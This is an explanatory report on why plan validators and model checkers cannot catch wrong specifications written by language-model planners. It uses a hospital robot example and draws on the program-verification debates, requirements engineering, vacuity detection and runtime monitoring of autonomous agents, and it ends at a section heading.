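# Hallucination in language-model planners, and why formal checkers cannot catch a wrong specification

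## Plans, models, specifications and checkers

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. Such problems arise in factories, elevators and space missions. For decades, planning programs needed a formal description of the problem, which an engineer had to write by hand. In the early 2020s, researchers began to try large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models can turn a request in ordinary English into a plan, or into a formal description that older planning software can then solve. Some of their answers are plausible but wrong, and such output is usually called hallucination.

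One defence is a checker, a program that decides by fixed rules whether a plan satisfies a formal specification of what it should achieve. Planning researchers have had good checkers since the early 2000s. But a checker has access only to the plan and the specification, not to what the person wanted. If the specification is wrong, a checker that works perfectly will approve a wrong plan. This report is about how often this happens with language models and what anyone can do about it, and following it requires a few formal concepts.

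### Planning tasks and PDDL

*Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), which presents a benchmark on translating text into planning notation, sets out the standard definition. It starts from a finite list of facts that can be true or false, such as "the robot is in the laboratory". A state is the set of facts that are true at one moment, and any fact outside the set is false. With *n* facts there are at most 2ⁿ states.

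An action *a* has three parts. Its preconditions, pre(*a*), are the facts that must hold before the action can happen. Its added facts, add(*a*), become true when it happens, and its deleted facts, del(*a*), become false. The transition rule gives the state that results from performing *a* in state *s*:

γ(*s*, *a*) = (*s* − del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*)

Applying an action removes the deleted facts from the state, then adds the new ones. All other facts stay the same, which is a substantial assumption about the world. For example, an open door in a planning model stays open if no action mentions it.

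A planning task combines the facts and actions with a starting state and a goal. The goal is a set of facts, and any state that contains all of them is a goal state, whatever else it contains. A plan is a sequence of actions meant to lead from the starting state to a goal state. It is valid if each action's preconditions hold when its turn comes and the last state is a goal state. A planner is a program that searches for a valid plan.

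Researchers write these tasks in the Planning Domain Definition Language, or PDDL, a common standard since 1998. A PDDL task comes in two files. The domain file defines the possible kinds of fact and the actions, with their preconditions and effects. These stay the same from job to job. The problem file lists one job's objects, starting state and goal. A hospital could keep one domain file for its robot and write a new problem file for every errand.

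### The blood sample

Suppose a nurse tells a hospital robot to take a blood sample to ward B and keep it cold. The sample is in the laboratory, and a corridor runs from there to the ward. The robot can carry the sample in a cool box or on an open tray.

The nurse's instruction to "keep it cold" leaves open how cold the sample must be and over what period. Drawing on long experience at the contractor TRW, Boehm (1983) reported in *Seven Basic Principles of Software Engineering* that requirements documents suffer less often from plain omissions than from ambiguities that look definitive but leave wide room for conflicting readings. He recommended rewriting each requirement until someone could test it. One testable version of the nurse's instruction is that the sample must be in the cool box whenever the robot is carrying it. Choosing this version involves a decision about what the nurse meant,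 which we assume is right for this example.

In PDDL, the action of loading the cool box looks like this:

```
(:action load-cool-box
  :parameters (?s - sample ?p - place)
  :precondition (and (robot-at ?p) (at ?s ?p))
  :effect (and (carried ?s) (in-cool-box ?s)
               (not (at ?s ?p))))
```

The names with question marks are placeholders that a plan replaces with actual objects. The precondition requires the robot and the sample to be in the same place. The effect adds two facts, that the robot carries the sample and that the sample is in the cool box. The "not" deletes the fact that the sample is at its earlier location.

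The domain needs three more actions. `load-tray` is the same as `load-cool-box` except that it does not add `in-cool-box`. `move` takes the robot from one place to a linked one, deleting its old position and adding the new one. `unload` requires the robot to be at a place and carrying the sample. It adds the fact that the sample is at that place and deletes `carried` and `in-cool-box`.

The problem file for the nurse's errand is short:

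```
(define (problem sample-to-ward-b)
  (:domain hospital)
  (:objects s1 - sample
            lab corridor ward-b - place)
  (:init (robot-at lab) (at s1 lab)
         (linked lab corridor)
         (linked corridor ward-b))
  (:goal (at s1 ward-b))
  (:constraints
    (always (imply (carried s1) (in-cool-box s1)))))
```

The `:init` lines give the starting state. The last two entries are the specification, which requires the sample to end up at ward B and to be in the cool box for the whole journey. A valid plan has four steps: load the cool box in the laboratory, move to the corridor, move to ward B, and unload.

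### How a validator checks the plan

VAL (Howey, Long and Fox, 2004) is the best-known checker for PDDL plans. It was first used to check several thousand plans at the third International Planning Competition. It takes the domain file, the problem file and a finished plan, and simulates the plan one action at a time, without searching for a plan itself. Before each action, it tests the preconditions against the current state. If they hold, it removes the deleted facts and adds the new ones. After the last action, it tests whether the goal holds.

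Here is the simulation for the blood sample, leaving out the two `linked` facts, which never change:

| Step | Action | Facts true afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | starting state | `robot-at lab`, `at s1 lab` |
| 1 | `load-cool-box s1 lab` | `robot-at lab`, `carried s1`, `in-cool-box s1` |
| 2 | `move lab corridor` | `robot-at corridor`, `carried s1`, `in-cool-box s1` |
| 3 | `move corridor ward-b` | `robot-at ward-b`, `carried s1`, `in-cool-box s1` |
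| 4 | `unload s1 ward-b` | `robot-at ward-b`, `at s1 ward-b` |

Every precondition holds when its turn comes, and the final state contains `at s1 ward-b`, so the plan reaches its goal.

If step 3 is left out, the robot is still in the corridor when it is due to unload at ward B, so the precondition `robot-at ward-b` is false and VAL rejects the plan. In its plainest setting, VAL reports only that the plan failed. A more verbose setting names the action that failed, and a further option gives advice based on the unmet precondition, which in this case is to make `robot-at ward-b` true. In general, the advice identifies the missing condition, and a person has to choose the action that would bring it about.

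A plan can also fail without any action failing. If the plan omits step 4 instead, the robot can still carry out every remaining step, but it ends in ward B with the sample still on board. Howey and colleagues call such a plan executable, because all its preconditions hold, but not valid, because the final state does not satisfy the goal.

VAL can handle much richer plans than this one. Fox and Long's *PDDL2.1* extended the language to actions that take time and to quantities such as fuel. VAL's developers used VAL on operations planning for Beagle 2, a Mars lander whose battery charge must never fall below a minimum while solar panels feed it and other equipment drains it. Because the charge can dip between the start and end of an interval, VAL has to solve the equations for the charge over the whole interval and check whether the curve crosses the limit. A temperature limit on the blood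 sample would need the same treatment, and the true-or-false fact `in-cool-box` is a much cruder substitute for such a limit.

VAL's verdict depends on the two files, on what PDDL means, and on VAL's own code. People can disagree about what PDDL means. Howey and colleagues wanted a shared tool partly because few researchers read a formal semantics in detail, and because even a planner proved sound is sound only relative to its developers' own formulation of the semantics. Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018) point out that VAL's speed optimizations sometimes obscure how the program relates to the semantics of PDDL, so the rules it applies may not be quite the intended ones. This is a real worry for safety-critical uses, but it is a different problem from a wrong specification, because even a flawless validator would take the goal as given.

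VAL is still in everyday use, including on plans that language models write. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, ran it on every plan in their experiments and discarded those that failed. A language model on its own guarantees neither soundness (producing only valid plans) nor completeness (finding a plan whenever one exists). Filtering its output through VAL guarantees soundness relative to the files, but not completeness.

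### Requirements about the whole journey

A basic goal describes only the final state, and that state is the same whether the sample reached ward B warm on the open tray or cold. To rule out the warm journey, the specification needs a statement about every state along the way, which can be written in temporal logic. The most common form, linear temporal logic (LTL), adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. The nurse's requirement becomes "always, if the robot carries the sample, then the sample is in the cool box". The "if" lets the sample stand outside the box in the laboratory beforehand and on the ward afterwards. All five states in the table satisfy the formula, but a plan that begins with `load-tray` breaks it at the first step. The `:constraints` entry in the problem file is this formula in the syntax of PDDL3, a later version of the language. The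 tool's home page at King's College London, *VAL is 'The Automatic Validation Tool For PDDL, including PDDL3 and PDDL+'*, lists that version in its title.

A validator follows a single plan, but model checking applies the same formulas to a whole model. A model checker explores every state that the actions can reach, and either establishes that the formula holds on every possible run or returns a run that breaks it. Given the hospital domain and the cool-box formula, it will return a run that starts with `load-tray`, because the model permits a warm journey even though the four-step plan keeps the sample cold. Exploring every state can take a lot of computing time. The example has eight facts that can change, so it has at most 2⁸ = 256 states, and each further fact doubles that maximum. In *A Framework for Test and Analysis*, a textbook chapter on software testing, Pezzè and Young (2008)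 class model checking as decidable for simple temporal properties but possibly intractable.

### What the nurse wants and what the files contain

The hospital example has four layers that are easy to confuse. The nurse's intent is what she wants, which is a usable sample on the right ward, presumably soon, and without the robot knocking anyone over. She said only part of that aloud. The specification is the formal statement of the goal and constraints, here the last two entries of the problem file. The model is the formal description of the starting state and of what each action requires and changes. The environment is the hospital itself, or a simulator of it, where the lift may be out of order and the ward door locked.

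PDDL splits the model across two files. The domain file contains only parts of the model, while the problem file contains both the starting state, which is part of the model, and the specification. Corrêa and colleagues use "PDDL specification" to mean both files together, as do many other papers. From here on, "specification" means only the goal and constraints, and "formalization" means the model and specification together. The narrower usage is helpful because a wrong goal and a wrong description of an action are different mistakes, and different methods find them.

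Software engineers have an older pair of terms for the checks between the layers, verification and validation. Barry Boehm tied verification to the question "Am I building the product right?" and validation to "Am I building the right product?", as the course slides in UC Irvine's *Requirements Verification and Validation* (2010) phrase them. The formal definitions that the slides take from Boehm's 1984 article separate the two less clearly. They define validation as evaluating finished software for compliance with its requirements, which sounds much like verification if the requirements are a written document. Pezzè and Young distinguish the terms more sharply. For them, verification compares two descriptions with each other, while validation compares a description with actual needs and therefore always involves human judgment.

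On that reading, checking a plan against its specification is verification, while checking that the specification fits the intent and that the model fits the hospital is validation. VAL's developers call it a plan *validation* tool, and the planning literature uses the same term, but VAL performs verification in Boehm's sense.

The distinction between verification and validation matters more in an automatic pipeline than in a team of engineers. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) observed that practitioners no longer tried to separate the two, and Easterbrook's *The Role of Independent V&V In Upstream Software Development Processes* (1996) agreed that the distinction mattered little in practice. These works described teams that did both jobs, so treating them as one did little harm. In an automatic pipeline, a program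 does the verification, and nobody may be doing the validation. Easterbrook also noted that software can pass exhaustive tests against its requirements and still be defective if the requirements are wrong.

Once the robot sets off, another program, called a monitor, can compare what happens with what the model or the specification allows. If the robot is still in the corridor after step 3 because the ward door was locked, the monitor can report a mismatch. Like VAL, it has no access to the nurse's intent. A bad step in the plan, a mistake in the model, a mistake in the specification and a locked door are four different problems, and VAL by itself catches only the bad step.

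### Where the language model comes in

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large amount of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. To answer a request, it computes a probability for every possible next token given the text so far. The software picks one, appends it, and repeats this until the answer is complete. Developers usually add further training, for instance on answers that people preferred or on problems whose solutions a program can check, and many recent models write out long intermediate working before they answer. This makes correct answers more likely. But generating text does not in itself include checking it against the hospital or what the nurse meant, and the same procedure can produce fluent answers whether they are right or wrong.

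In planning, hallucination covers two cases, though the term is also used more broadly for errors such as invented facts and citations. A language model may write a wrong plan, such as one that unloads the sample in the corridor, which VAL will catch if the formalization is sound. Or it may write a wrong formalization, which is harder to notice. Zuo and colleagues separate three levels of success for the PDDL that a language model produces. It is parseable if it follows the syntax, solvable if some plan exists for it, and semantically correct only if it describes the same task as the original text. A problem file that wrongly sends the blood sample to ward D is parseable and solvable, and a planner will find a plan for it that VAL accepts.

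## 1979 to 2000: why a proof cannot vouch for its specification

Decades before chatbots, computer scientists argued about the same gap that lets a checker approve a delivery to the wrong ward. They were debating program verification, the attempt to prove by logic that a program meets its specification. The University at Buffalo's *Can Programs Be Verified?* (2012), a bibliography of the dispute, opens with statements by C. A. R. Hoare, one of the field's founders, who called programming an exact science in which anyone can in principle deduce everything a program will do from its text alone. Critics attacked this view from several directions. Some of their arguments concern wrong specifications, and these apply equally to a robot with a PDDL file.

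### The step that no proof covers

The best-known early attack on program verification is *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979). Its main argument is that people come to believe a mathematical proof through a social process in which colleagues discuss it, referees read it, and others restate it and use it in their own work, finding errors along the way. Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour conjecture stood for eleven years before Heawood found the flaw. Proofs about programs don't get this scrutiny, because they are too long, shallow and dull for anyone to want to read. De Millo and colleagues concluded that such proofs could not raise anyone's confidence in a program.

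This matters less for plans, because VAL does the tedious checking without a human reader and a four-step plan is far easier to check than an operating system. De Millo and colleagues doubted that anyone could build an automatic verifier for real software, but they considered what would follow if someone did. A programmer feeds in 300 lines of code and some hours later gets back a 20,000-line proof and the message "VERIFIED". He then knows that the program matches its specification, but not how reliable or safe it is, within what limits it works, or what happens beyond them.

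The paper also contains a logical objection that its authors thought too obvious to be controversial. People's requirements for a program start out informal, but the program is formal, so someone has to translate one into the other, and that step cannot itself be formal. A proof can only relate formal statements to each other, so it cannot cover this step. In the hospital, it is the step from "keep it cold" to the cool-box constraint.

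De Millo and colleagues added that agreement between a program and its specification is informative only if the two have independent origins. When a program fails, the team revises the program or the specification in light of the other. They saw this as a normal part of design, but it weakens the proof as evidence. Likewise, if a language model misreads the nurse's request as "ward D" and then writes both the plan and the problem file, the two will agree and both will be wrong.

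They also did not expect specifications to be easier to get right than programs. The specification of a textbook algorithm is short and may stay the same for decades, but the specification of a working system is often about as long as the system itself and can change daily. Computing the French national railway's payroll, for instance, required more than 3,000 pay rates.

De Millo and colleagues also worried about how declaring a program verified would affect the people who rely on it. The designers of Euclid, a programming language for verified programs, made no special provision for run-time errors because they expected verified programs not to have any. De Millo and colleagues thought that a system built this way would fail badly when it did fail, since its designers would have removed the redundancy that could have contained the damage.

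Readers disagreed about the paper. Allan Pomerantz, a manager of business computing, thanked the journal in a *Letter to the Editor* that November for explaining why he should not look for formal proofs of his programs. Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist who works on verification, also wrote a *Letter to the Editor* in Communications of the ACM. In a later note on it, he credits the paper with excellent observations but thinks it drew the wrong conclusions, partly because it set sensible engineers who ignore verification against naive enthusiasts who expect everything from it. His criticism seems fair, because the informal step limits what a proof is about but is no reason to avoid proofs.

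### The moon over Greenland

In October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported many Soviet missiles heading for the United States. Its radar had picked up the rising moon. The people assessing the threat did not believe the alarm, partly because Khrushchev was in New York, and nobody launched a counter-attack. In *The Limits of Correctness*, Brian Cantwell Smith (1985) argued that a proof that the warning system was correct would not have prevented the false alarm.

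Smith, a computer scientist at Xerox and Stanford, explained this by noting that a program works entirely in terms of a model, a simplified picture of the world. A model has to leave things out to be useful. A model for prescribing drugs might include the patient's weight but not their taste in music. The model behind the Thule system left out the moon. Logicians have exact methods for showing that a program fits a model, but Smith argued that nobody had a theory of how a model fits the world, which is where systems often fail.

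A specification does not close this gap, because it uses the terms of the same model. If the model leaves out the moon, so does the specification, and a proof that the program meets the specification can still succeed. Smith made the same point about simulations, which also run inside the model. The point applies to VAL's simulation of the blood sample, in which `in-cool-box` stays true for the whole journey whether or not the ice in the box has melted.

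A specification can also be wrong when the outside world plays no part. Smith imagined someone writing a program to factor numbers, with this specification:

Given a number *C*, produce *A* and *B* such that *A* × *B* = *C*.

The author proves that the program meets the specification, tries it on 14 expecting 2 and 7, and gets 1 and 14. The proof is valid because the program always returns 1 and *C*, and 1 × *C* = *C*. The author wanted factors other than 1 but forgot to write that down. Adding the conditions *A* ≠ 1 and *B* ≠ 1 excludes this answer, but then the program might return −1 and −14, which satisfy the new specification too. Each time, the author discovers the fault by comparing the output with what they wanted, not from the proof.

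Such repairs have no obvious end. Smith gave the example of a refrigerator, whose specification might require a temperature between 3 and 6 degrees, a power limit of 200 watts and a manufacturing cost under $100. The buyer also expects it not to weigh more than a ton, and not to fling projectiles when someone opens the door. A contract between people can leave these expectations to common sense, but Smith thought that programs had none, and that no specification could include everything its author wants.

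He proposed that computer scientists call the result of a proof "relative consistency" instead of "correctness", because it shows only that two formal descriptions agree. He still thought proofs were worth having, because trying to construct one forces people to spell out their model and exposes many simple bugs. But this benefit depends on a person doing the work. If a language model writes the files and VAL checks them, perhaps nobody has to think through what the files describe.

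Smith also asked whose intent should count. Suppose the public wants peace, the president takes this to mean a strong defence, the defence department takes that to mean nuclear weapons, and so on down to a technician who must write a program that reacts to a voltage on a wire. The program may do exactly what the technician's instructions require and still fail the public. The hospital example avoids this difficulty because only the nurse's intent counts in it, although the patient and the hospital's managers may want other things from the same errand.

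### Fetzer and his critics

In *Program Verification* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer went further than Smith. He argued that the idea of program verification rests on confusing algorithms with programs. An algorithm is a logical structure, so people can prove things about it. A program running on a machine causes physical events, and deduction cannot establish with certainty what a physical object will do. He concluded that a completely reliable method of guaranteeing a program's performance is impossible even in theory.

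The University at Buffalo bibliography lists fourteen letters and one article responding to Fetzer, all published in 1989 in *Communications of the ACM*, where his own article had appeared. Ten researchers signed the angriest letter, which the journal printed with two replies under the title *Editorial Process Verification* (Communications of the ACM, 1989). They called Fetzer's article ill-informed, irresponsible and dangerous, and said he was attacking a straw man, since the field did not aim at an absolute guarantee about programs running on hardware. Fetzer replied that the position was not a straw man because Hoare held it. He distinguished absolute verification, which is conclusive but does not apply to physical systems, from relative verification, which applies to them but is not conclusive. The editor, Peter Denning, defended the decision to publish, saying the article had gone through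 four reviewers and four rounds of revision.

The logician Jon Barwise (1989), in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, summarized the more substantial replies for mathematicians. William Bevier, Michael Smith and William Young conceded that a physical logic gate does not always behave like its mathematical counterpart, but they considered the difference small enough to ignore. They argued that denying any relation between the two would make physical science impossible. John Dobson and Brian Randell thought that the verifiers had oversold their methods and that Fetzer had mistaken evidence that a program will work for an explanation of why it must.

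Barwise answered that every application of mathematics to the world has this gap. Theorems proved about a mathematical model hold for the real thing only if the model fits it closely enough. The fit usually cannot be proved, but experience can give good reasons to trust it. Barwise thought that models of computers were better than most in this respect, because people build computers and understand how they work. He called the failure to distinguish a model from the thing it represents the "Fallacy of Identification", and thought that verifiers sometimes committed it. Lawrence Paulson, who co-wrote one of the 1989 letters, still wonders in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* (2025) what a man with Fetzer's training in logic was thinking.

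Fetzer's critics seem to have had the better argument about computers, because real processors depart from their mathematical models rarely enough for people to rely on those models. But Barwise's defence works less well for a hospital, where somebody may lock a door or forget to freeze an ice pack. The debate was also about the gap between an abstract program and the same program running on a machine, not about whether the specification was wrong.

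There was less disagreement about specifications than the tone of the letters suggests. Nancy Leveson, one of the ten signatories, later argued in a column on software safety that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models", and that almost all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements. The blogger egdaylight quotes the column.

### Requirements and domain knowledge

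Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson's 1997 paper "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering" describes how a specification relates to what people want. In Zave's summary, requirements are only about the environment. People at the hospital want a cold blood sample on ward B, and they want the robot's wheels to turn only to get it there.

The scheme has three kinds of statement. Requirements, *R*, describe what people want to be true of the environment. Domain knowledge, *K*, describes what is true of the environment whatever the machine does. The specification, *S*, describes how the machine will behave where it meets the environment. The specification is good enough if

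*S*, *K* ⊢ *R*

The symbol ⊢ means that the right side follows logically from the left. In *A reference model for requirements engineering*, Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023) teach this to students as the Zave–Jackson validation formula.

In the hospital, the requirement *R* might be that the sample reaches ward B cold, and the specification *S* that the robot puts it in the cool box, drives to the ward and unloads it. *R* follows from *S* only with some domain knowledge *K*, for instance that the cool box keeps its contents cold for the whole trip. If the ice has melted, this part of *K* is false, and the robot can do everything in *S* while the sample gets warm.

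Zave and Jackson use "specification" to mean the behaviour of the machine, which corresponds to the plan in the planning example. The PDDL model corresponds to *K*, and the goal and constraints are a written version of *R*. In these terms, VAL checks that the plan and the model together imply the goal and constraints.

In this scheme, formal symbols also get their meaning from designations. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a course page that takes its definitions from Zave and Jackson, defines a designation as an informal description of what a basic formal term means in the environment. A designation for `in-cool-box` might read: "the sample is inside the closed box, and the box contains a frozen ice pack". If someone deletes the word "frozen", every proof that uses `in-cool-box` remains valid, but the result is less useful to the nurse because the ice pack may have thawed. The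 informal step that De Millo and colleagues pointed out remains, but as a list of definitions that people can read and dispute.

### The argument from the checker's inputs

The debates from 1979 to 1997 mixed several problems together. One of them, the gap between a specification and its author's intent, can be explained with a short argument that does not depend on hardware, proof length or the quality of the checker.

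A checker takes a plan *π*, a model *M* and a specification *S*, and computes a verdict:

verdict = *C*(*π*, *M*, *S*)

VAL's verdict depends only on its three inputs, which do not include the user's intent. Suppose two nurses, Ann and Ben, have identical files, including the cool-box constraint, and the same four-step plan. Ann needs her sample kept cold, but chilling would ruin Ben's test, and the language model wrongly added the constraint when it translated his request. VAL has to accept the plan in both cases.

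The checker is right both times that the plan satisfies the specification. But only one of the two nurses, Ann, will get what she wants from the plan, so accepting it is wrong for Ben, while rejecting it would have been wrong for Ann. A better checker would not help, because any checker that computes its verdict from these three inputs must give both nurses the same verdict.

A verdict that the plan is valid is still some evidence for the nurses that it is useful, because formalizations are usually related to what people asked for. The strength of that evidence depends on how often whoever wrote the formalization gets it wrong, which the checker cannot measure.

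Executing the plan adds a fourth input, a trace *T* of what happened in the environment. A monitor can use the trace to detect that the model was wrong about the hospital. But Ann's and Ben's traces may also be identical, with the same route and sample temperature of 4 degrees on arrival. If so, a program that computes its answer from *π*, *M*, *S* and *T* must still give both nurses the same answer. The traces could differ if they included the nurse's reaction, because Ben might send the sample back.

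Further input about Ben's intent would help. He could answer a question about temperature or describe a delivery he would reject. If his request names the test, a hospital rule about which tests need chilled samples would also be enough, because it records what people who order that test generally want. A language model's general knowledge of blood tests might serve the same purpose, though less reliably. In each case, the additional input exposes the error, and it limits how much information about the intent the checker can use.

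Ben could reduce the number of errors by writing down everything he wants and giving that to the checker, but this would not avoid the problem, because the longer document is also a specification. Two people can sign the same long document and want different things, and Smith's refrigerator example suggests that the document would never be complete.

People easily take the word "verified" to cover more than a comparison of files, and Smith objected to the word "correctness" for this reason. The argument therefore needs stating, even though it is logically simple and may seem obvious, since nobody expects VAL to know what its users intend.

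### Four errors on the hospital robot

Errors in the plan, the model and the specification are found at different times, and some are never found. The table gives four examples from the blood-sample errand.

| Error | Checker, before the trip | Monitor, during the trip | Nurse, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plan skips the pick-up | Rejects the plan | Has nothing to do, because the robot never leaves | Waits for a corrected plan |
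| The model lacks a precondition: the ward door must be unlocked | Accepts the plan | Reports a mismatch at the door | Notices that the sample is late |
| The model has a needless precondition: the lift needs a key | Accepts a plan that avoids the lift | Finds nothing | Probably notices nothing |
| The specification omits the cool box | Accepts the plan | Finds nothing | Receives a warm sample |

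VAL rejects the first plan at `unload`, because the robot is not carrying the sample.

The second case is the locked ward door again. The model does not include doors, so VAL accepts the plan. The monitor can detect that the robot is still in the corridor, but it cannot determine whether the model needs a new precondition or the robot has a broken wheel.

In the third case, the hospital also has a lift that goes straight from the laboratory to ward B. The model includes an action for taking the lift, but its precondition is that the robot has a key, which it doesn't. This precondition is a mistake, because the real lift only requires the push of a button. The planner therefore sends the robot along the corridor. VAL accepts the plan, each step turns out as predicted, and the robot takes the slow route on every errand until someone investigates.

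A mismatch appears only when a prediction fails, and the robot tests the model's predictions only for the actions it performs. A missing precondition allows an action that will fail, and the robot may well attempt it. A needless precondition rules out an action that would succeed, so the robot never tries it and no prediction fails. This second error could still come to light if builders closed the corridor, because the planner would then find no plan and an engineer might ask why the lift was not an option.

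In the fourth case, the problem file has the right goal but lacks the cool-box constraint. A plan that uses the open tray now satisfies the file and is as long as one that uses the box, so the planner may choose either. If it chooses the tray, the robot carries the sample to ward B and unloads it there, as the model predicts. The monitor can't check the sample's temperature because the model doesn't include temperatures. On another day the planner may choose the box and the sample will arrive cold, which makes the error harder to trace. The nurse will notice a warm sample if she feels the tube or measures its temperature. Otherwise, the first sign may be a strange test result.

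### Faults that a checker can find in a specification

A program can detect some wrong specifications, such as those that contradict themselves, without knowing the author's intent. Suppose the nurse asks the robot not to pick up the sample before she releases it, and a language model turns this into "always, the sample is not carried". If the specification also requires the robot to eventually carry the sample, no sequence of states can satisfy both requirements. A program can establish this from the two formulas alone.

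A specification can also be free of contradiction but impossible to satisfy in a particular model. If the nurse wants the sample to stay in the cool box after delivery, the goal becomes:

```
(:goal (and (at s1 ward-b) (in-cool-box s1)))
```

In the hospital domain, only `unload` can add the fact that the sample is at ward B, and it also deletes `in-cool-box`. Loading the box again deletes the fact that the sample is at the ward. The robot can be in three places, and the sample can be in one of those places, in the box, or on the tray, so there are at most 15 reachable states. A planner can search them all and report that no plan exists. This shows that the goal and the model are incompatible, but not which of them to change. Here the goal is reasonable, and the model needs an action for leaving the whole box at the ward.

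A specification can also be too easy to satisfy. Peter Ladkin used such a specification in *Fetzer* (2019), a post to a system-safety mailing list, to refute Fetzer's claim that program verification is impossible. Everything satisfies a specification that is logically equivalent to "true", so a proof that a real, running program meets it takes one step. The refutation works, but the proof is no use to anyone who wants to know what the program does.

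Often only part of a specification is idle, which is harder to see. In 1997, Ilan Beer and colleagues published a method for detecting this in model checking, under the name of vacuity detection. Suppose a language model declares a fact called `in-transit` and uses it in the constraint, where the actions use `carried`:

always (`in-transit s1` → `in-cool-box s1`)

The arrow means "if … then". No action makes `in-transit` true, so the "if" part is always false. The formula therefore holds on every run, including those with the sample on the open tray, and a model checker would report success.

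A formula holds vacuously in a model if it is true there and contains some part that anyone could replace with anything else without making it false. For an "if … then" formula like this one, it is enough to try the least favourable replacement for the "then" part, which is "false":

always (`in-transit s1` → false)

This new formula requires that `in-transit` is never true, and it also holds in the model. The cool box therefore had no effect on the original result, and the tool can warn the user. When the constraint uses `carried` instead, the corresponding formula, "always (`carried s1` → false)", fails on the four-step plan as soon as the robot loads the sample. The plan therefore satisfies the original constraint only because the sample is in the box.

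These tests are consistent with the argument about Ann and Ben. Both nurses would get the same warning, and both would find it useful, because people rarely intend a requirement that is impossible or has no effect. That assumption about what people want is the extra information the tests rely on, and it has exceptions. For example, a rule that the robot must stop if the fire alarm sounds is vacuous in a model without fire alarms, but the hospital may still want to keep it.

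None of the tests would have saved the sample in the fourth row of the table. Without the cool-box constraint, the specification is just `at s1 ward-b`. It passes every test because it is consistent, a plan can achieve it, and it is false at the start, so the robot has to act to make it true.

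## 2001 to 2021: testing the verified model against the world

In the hospital example, a monitor can catch a locked ward door but not a missing cool-box constraint. In 2001, Klaus Havelund and Grigore Roşu published a method for checking the events of a running program against formulas in temporal logic, an early example of runtime verification. The formulas in such work usually describe what the program should do. Over the next two decades, researchers in robotics and control also used monitors to test whether the world behaves as a proof assumes.

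### Verifying what an agent decides

Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013), in *Verifying autonomous systems*, argued that no model of the world can be perfect, so they tried to do without one. They verified only the choices of the agent, the program that makes a system's high-level decisions. The agent stores "beliefs", which it derives from its sensors and which may be false. A model checker gives the agent every possible combination of sensor reports and tests whether the agent ever chooses an action that it believes leads to danger.

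Fisher and colleagues give the example of a satellite that has to stay on a set path. Nobody can prove that it will, since a broken fuel line may push it off. They proved that once the agent controlling it detects that the satellite has left the path, the agent adopts the goal of returning. When they tried to prove that the satellite would always get back, the proof failed and exposed a bug: a new order arriving during a repair could make the satellite head for two places at once.

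Proofs of this kind cover the agent's decisions but not their effects. A rescue robot that misses a survivor under the rubble and leaves still counts as correct, because it made the best decision it could with the information it had. The article left it to other methods to check whether the agent's beliefs are accurate.

### One set of assumptions for the proof and the monitor

Trying every combination of reports takes a lot of computation. A cruise-control agent might have four beliefs: that it is safe to accelerate, that the car is at the speed limit, that the driver is braking, and that the driver is accelerating. This gives 2⁴ = 16 combinations each time the agent reads its sensors. Some seem unrealistic, such as a driver pressing both pedals, and leaving them out shortens the search. But if the software fails whenever both pedals are down, and the model checker never tries this case,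 the proof will succeed and a real driver may crash.

*Recognising Assumption Violations in Autonomous Systems Verification* (Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues, 2018) proposed writing such assumptions down once and using them first for the proof and then for a monitor. A journal version, *Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems* (Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues, 2021), describes the method in full.

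An engineer starts by listing the agent's beliefs and actions, then adds constraints in a notation close to English. A "when" constraint permits one belief only while another holds. For example, the driver accelerates only when it is safe. A "before" constraint sets an order, and a "cause" constraint links an action to the belief that should follow it. For the hospital robot, a "cause" constraint could link moving from the corridor to ward B to the belief `robot-at ward-b`.

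A compiler turns the constraints into a single formal expression that describes every permitted sequence of events. An event is an action by the agent, or the appearance or disappearance of a belief. Another program uses this expression to generate an artificial environment for the model checker, which tests the agent against every combination of reports the constraints permit.

If the agent passes, a monitor connected to the real system uses the same expression to track which events may come next. The monitor moves to its next state after a permitted event and reports a violation after any other. If the hospital robot finds the ward door locked and starts to unload anyway, the monitor reports a violation because the belief `robot-at ward-b` should have come first.

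A violation means that the system is in a situation the model checker never explored, so the proof no longer applies. Ferrando and colleagues call this an unverified state. It does not mean that an accident is about to happen. During testing, developers can correct the assumption and run the model checker again. After deployment, the system needs some other protection, such as a failsafe or a human who can take over.

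The cruise-control proof had to show that, once the car has believed it is safe to accelerate, it always eventually either believes so again or brakes. A second case was a simulated version of the Curiosity rover patrolling four points on Mars. The assumptions made a large difference to the cost of model checking:

| Case | Without assumptions | With assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, 2018 version | 949 states, 20 min 4 s | 355 states, 4 min 45 s |
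| Cruise control, 2021 version | 7,378 states, 12 min 7 s | 2,947 states, 4 min 33 s |
| Mars rover, 2021 | ran out of memory | 10,438 states, 51 s |

To test the monitor, Ferrando and colleagues changed the cruise-control program so that the driver could always override it. The requirement was now false in general, because a driver who keeps accelerating in danger prevents the car from braking. It could still be proved on the assumption that drivers never do this. The proof was sound, but when the researchers broke its assumption in a motorway simulator, they were able to cause a crash. The monitor logged a violation at the moment of the unsafe acceleration.

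In the rover test, the researchers made the camera mast fail to open. The monitor responded only to events, and the absence of the expected belief that the mast was open did not count as one. The monitor therefore reported nothing until the rover issued its next command, to turn its wheels. It needed only about 0.68 milliseconds to process each event, so computing time did not cause the delay.

The assumptions themselves can come from an uncomfortable source. Dinh and Holvoet, in *A framework for verifying autonomous robotic agents against environment assumptions*, verified the decisions of a drone that inspects pylons by proving a formula of this form:

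assumptions → requirement

They drew some of the assumptions from their knowledge of the application and others from counterexamples that the model checker returned. One assumption is that the drone's altitude falls to zero only when it performs its landing action, which rules out a crash. A crash away from the landing site would violate the requirement that the drone come down only there. Dinh and Holvoet want such assumptions written out because they are the conditions under which the guarantee holds. If the assumptions contradict each other, the formula is true whatever the drone does, a problem familiar from vacuity detection.

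### ModelPlex: deriving the monitor from the proof

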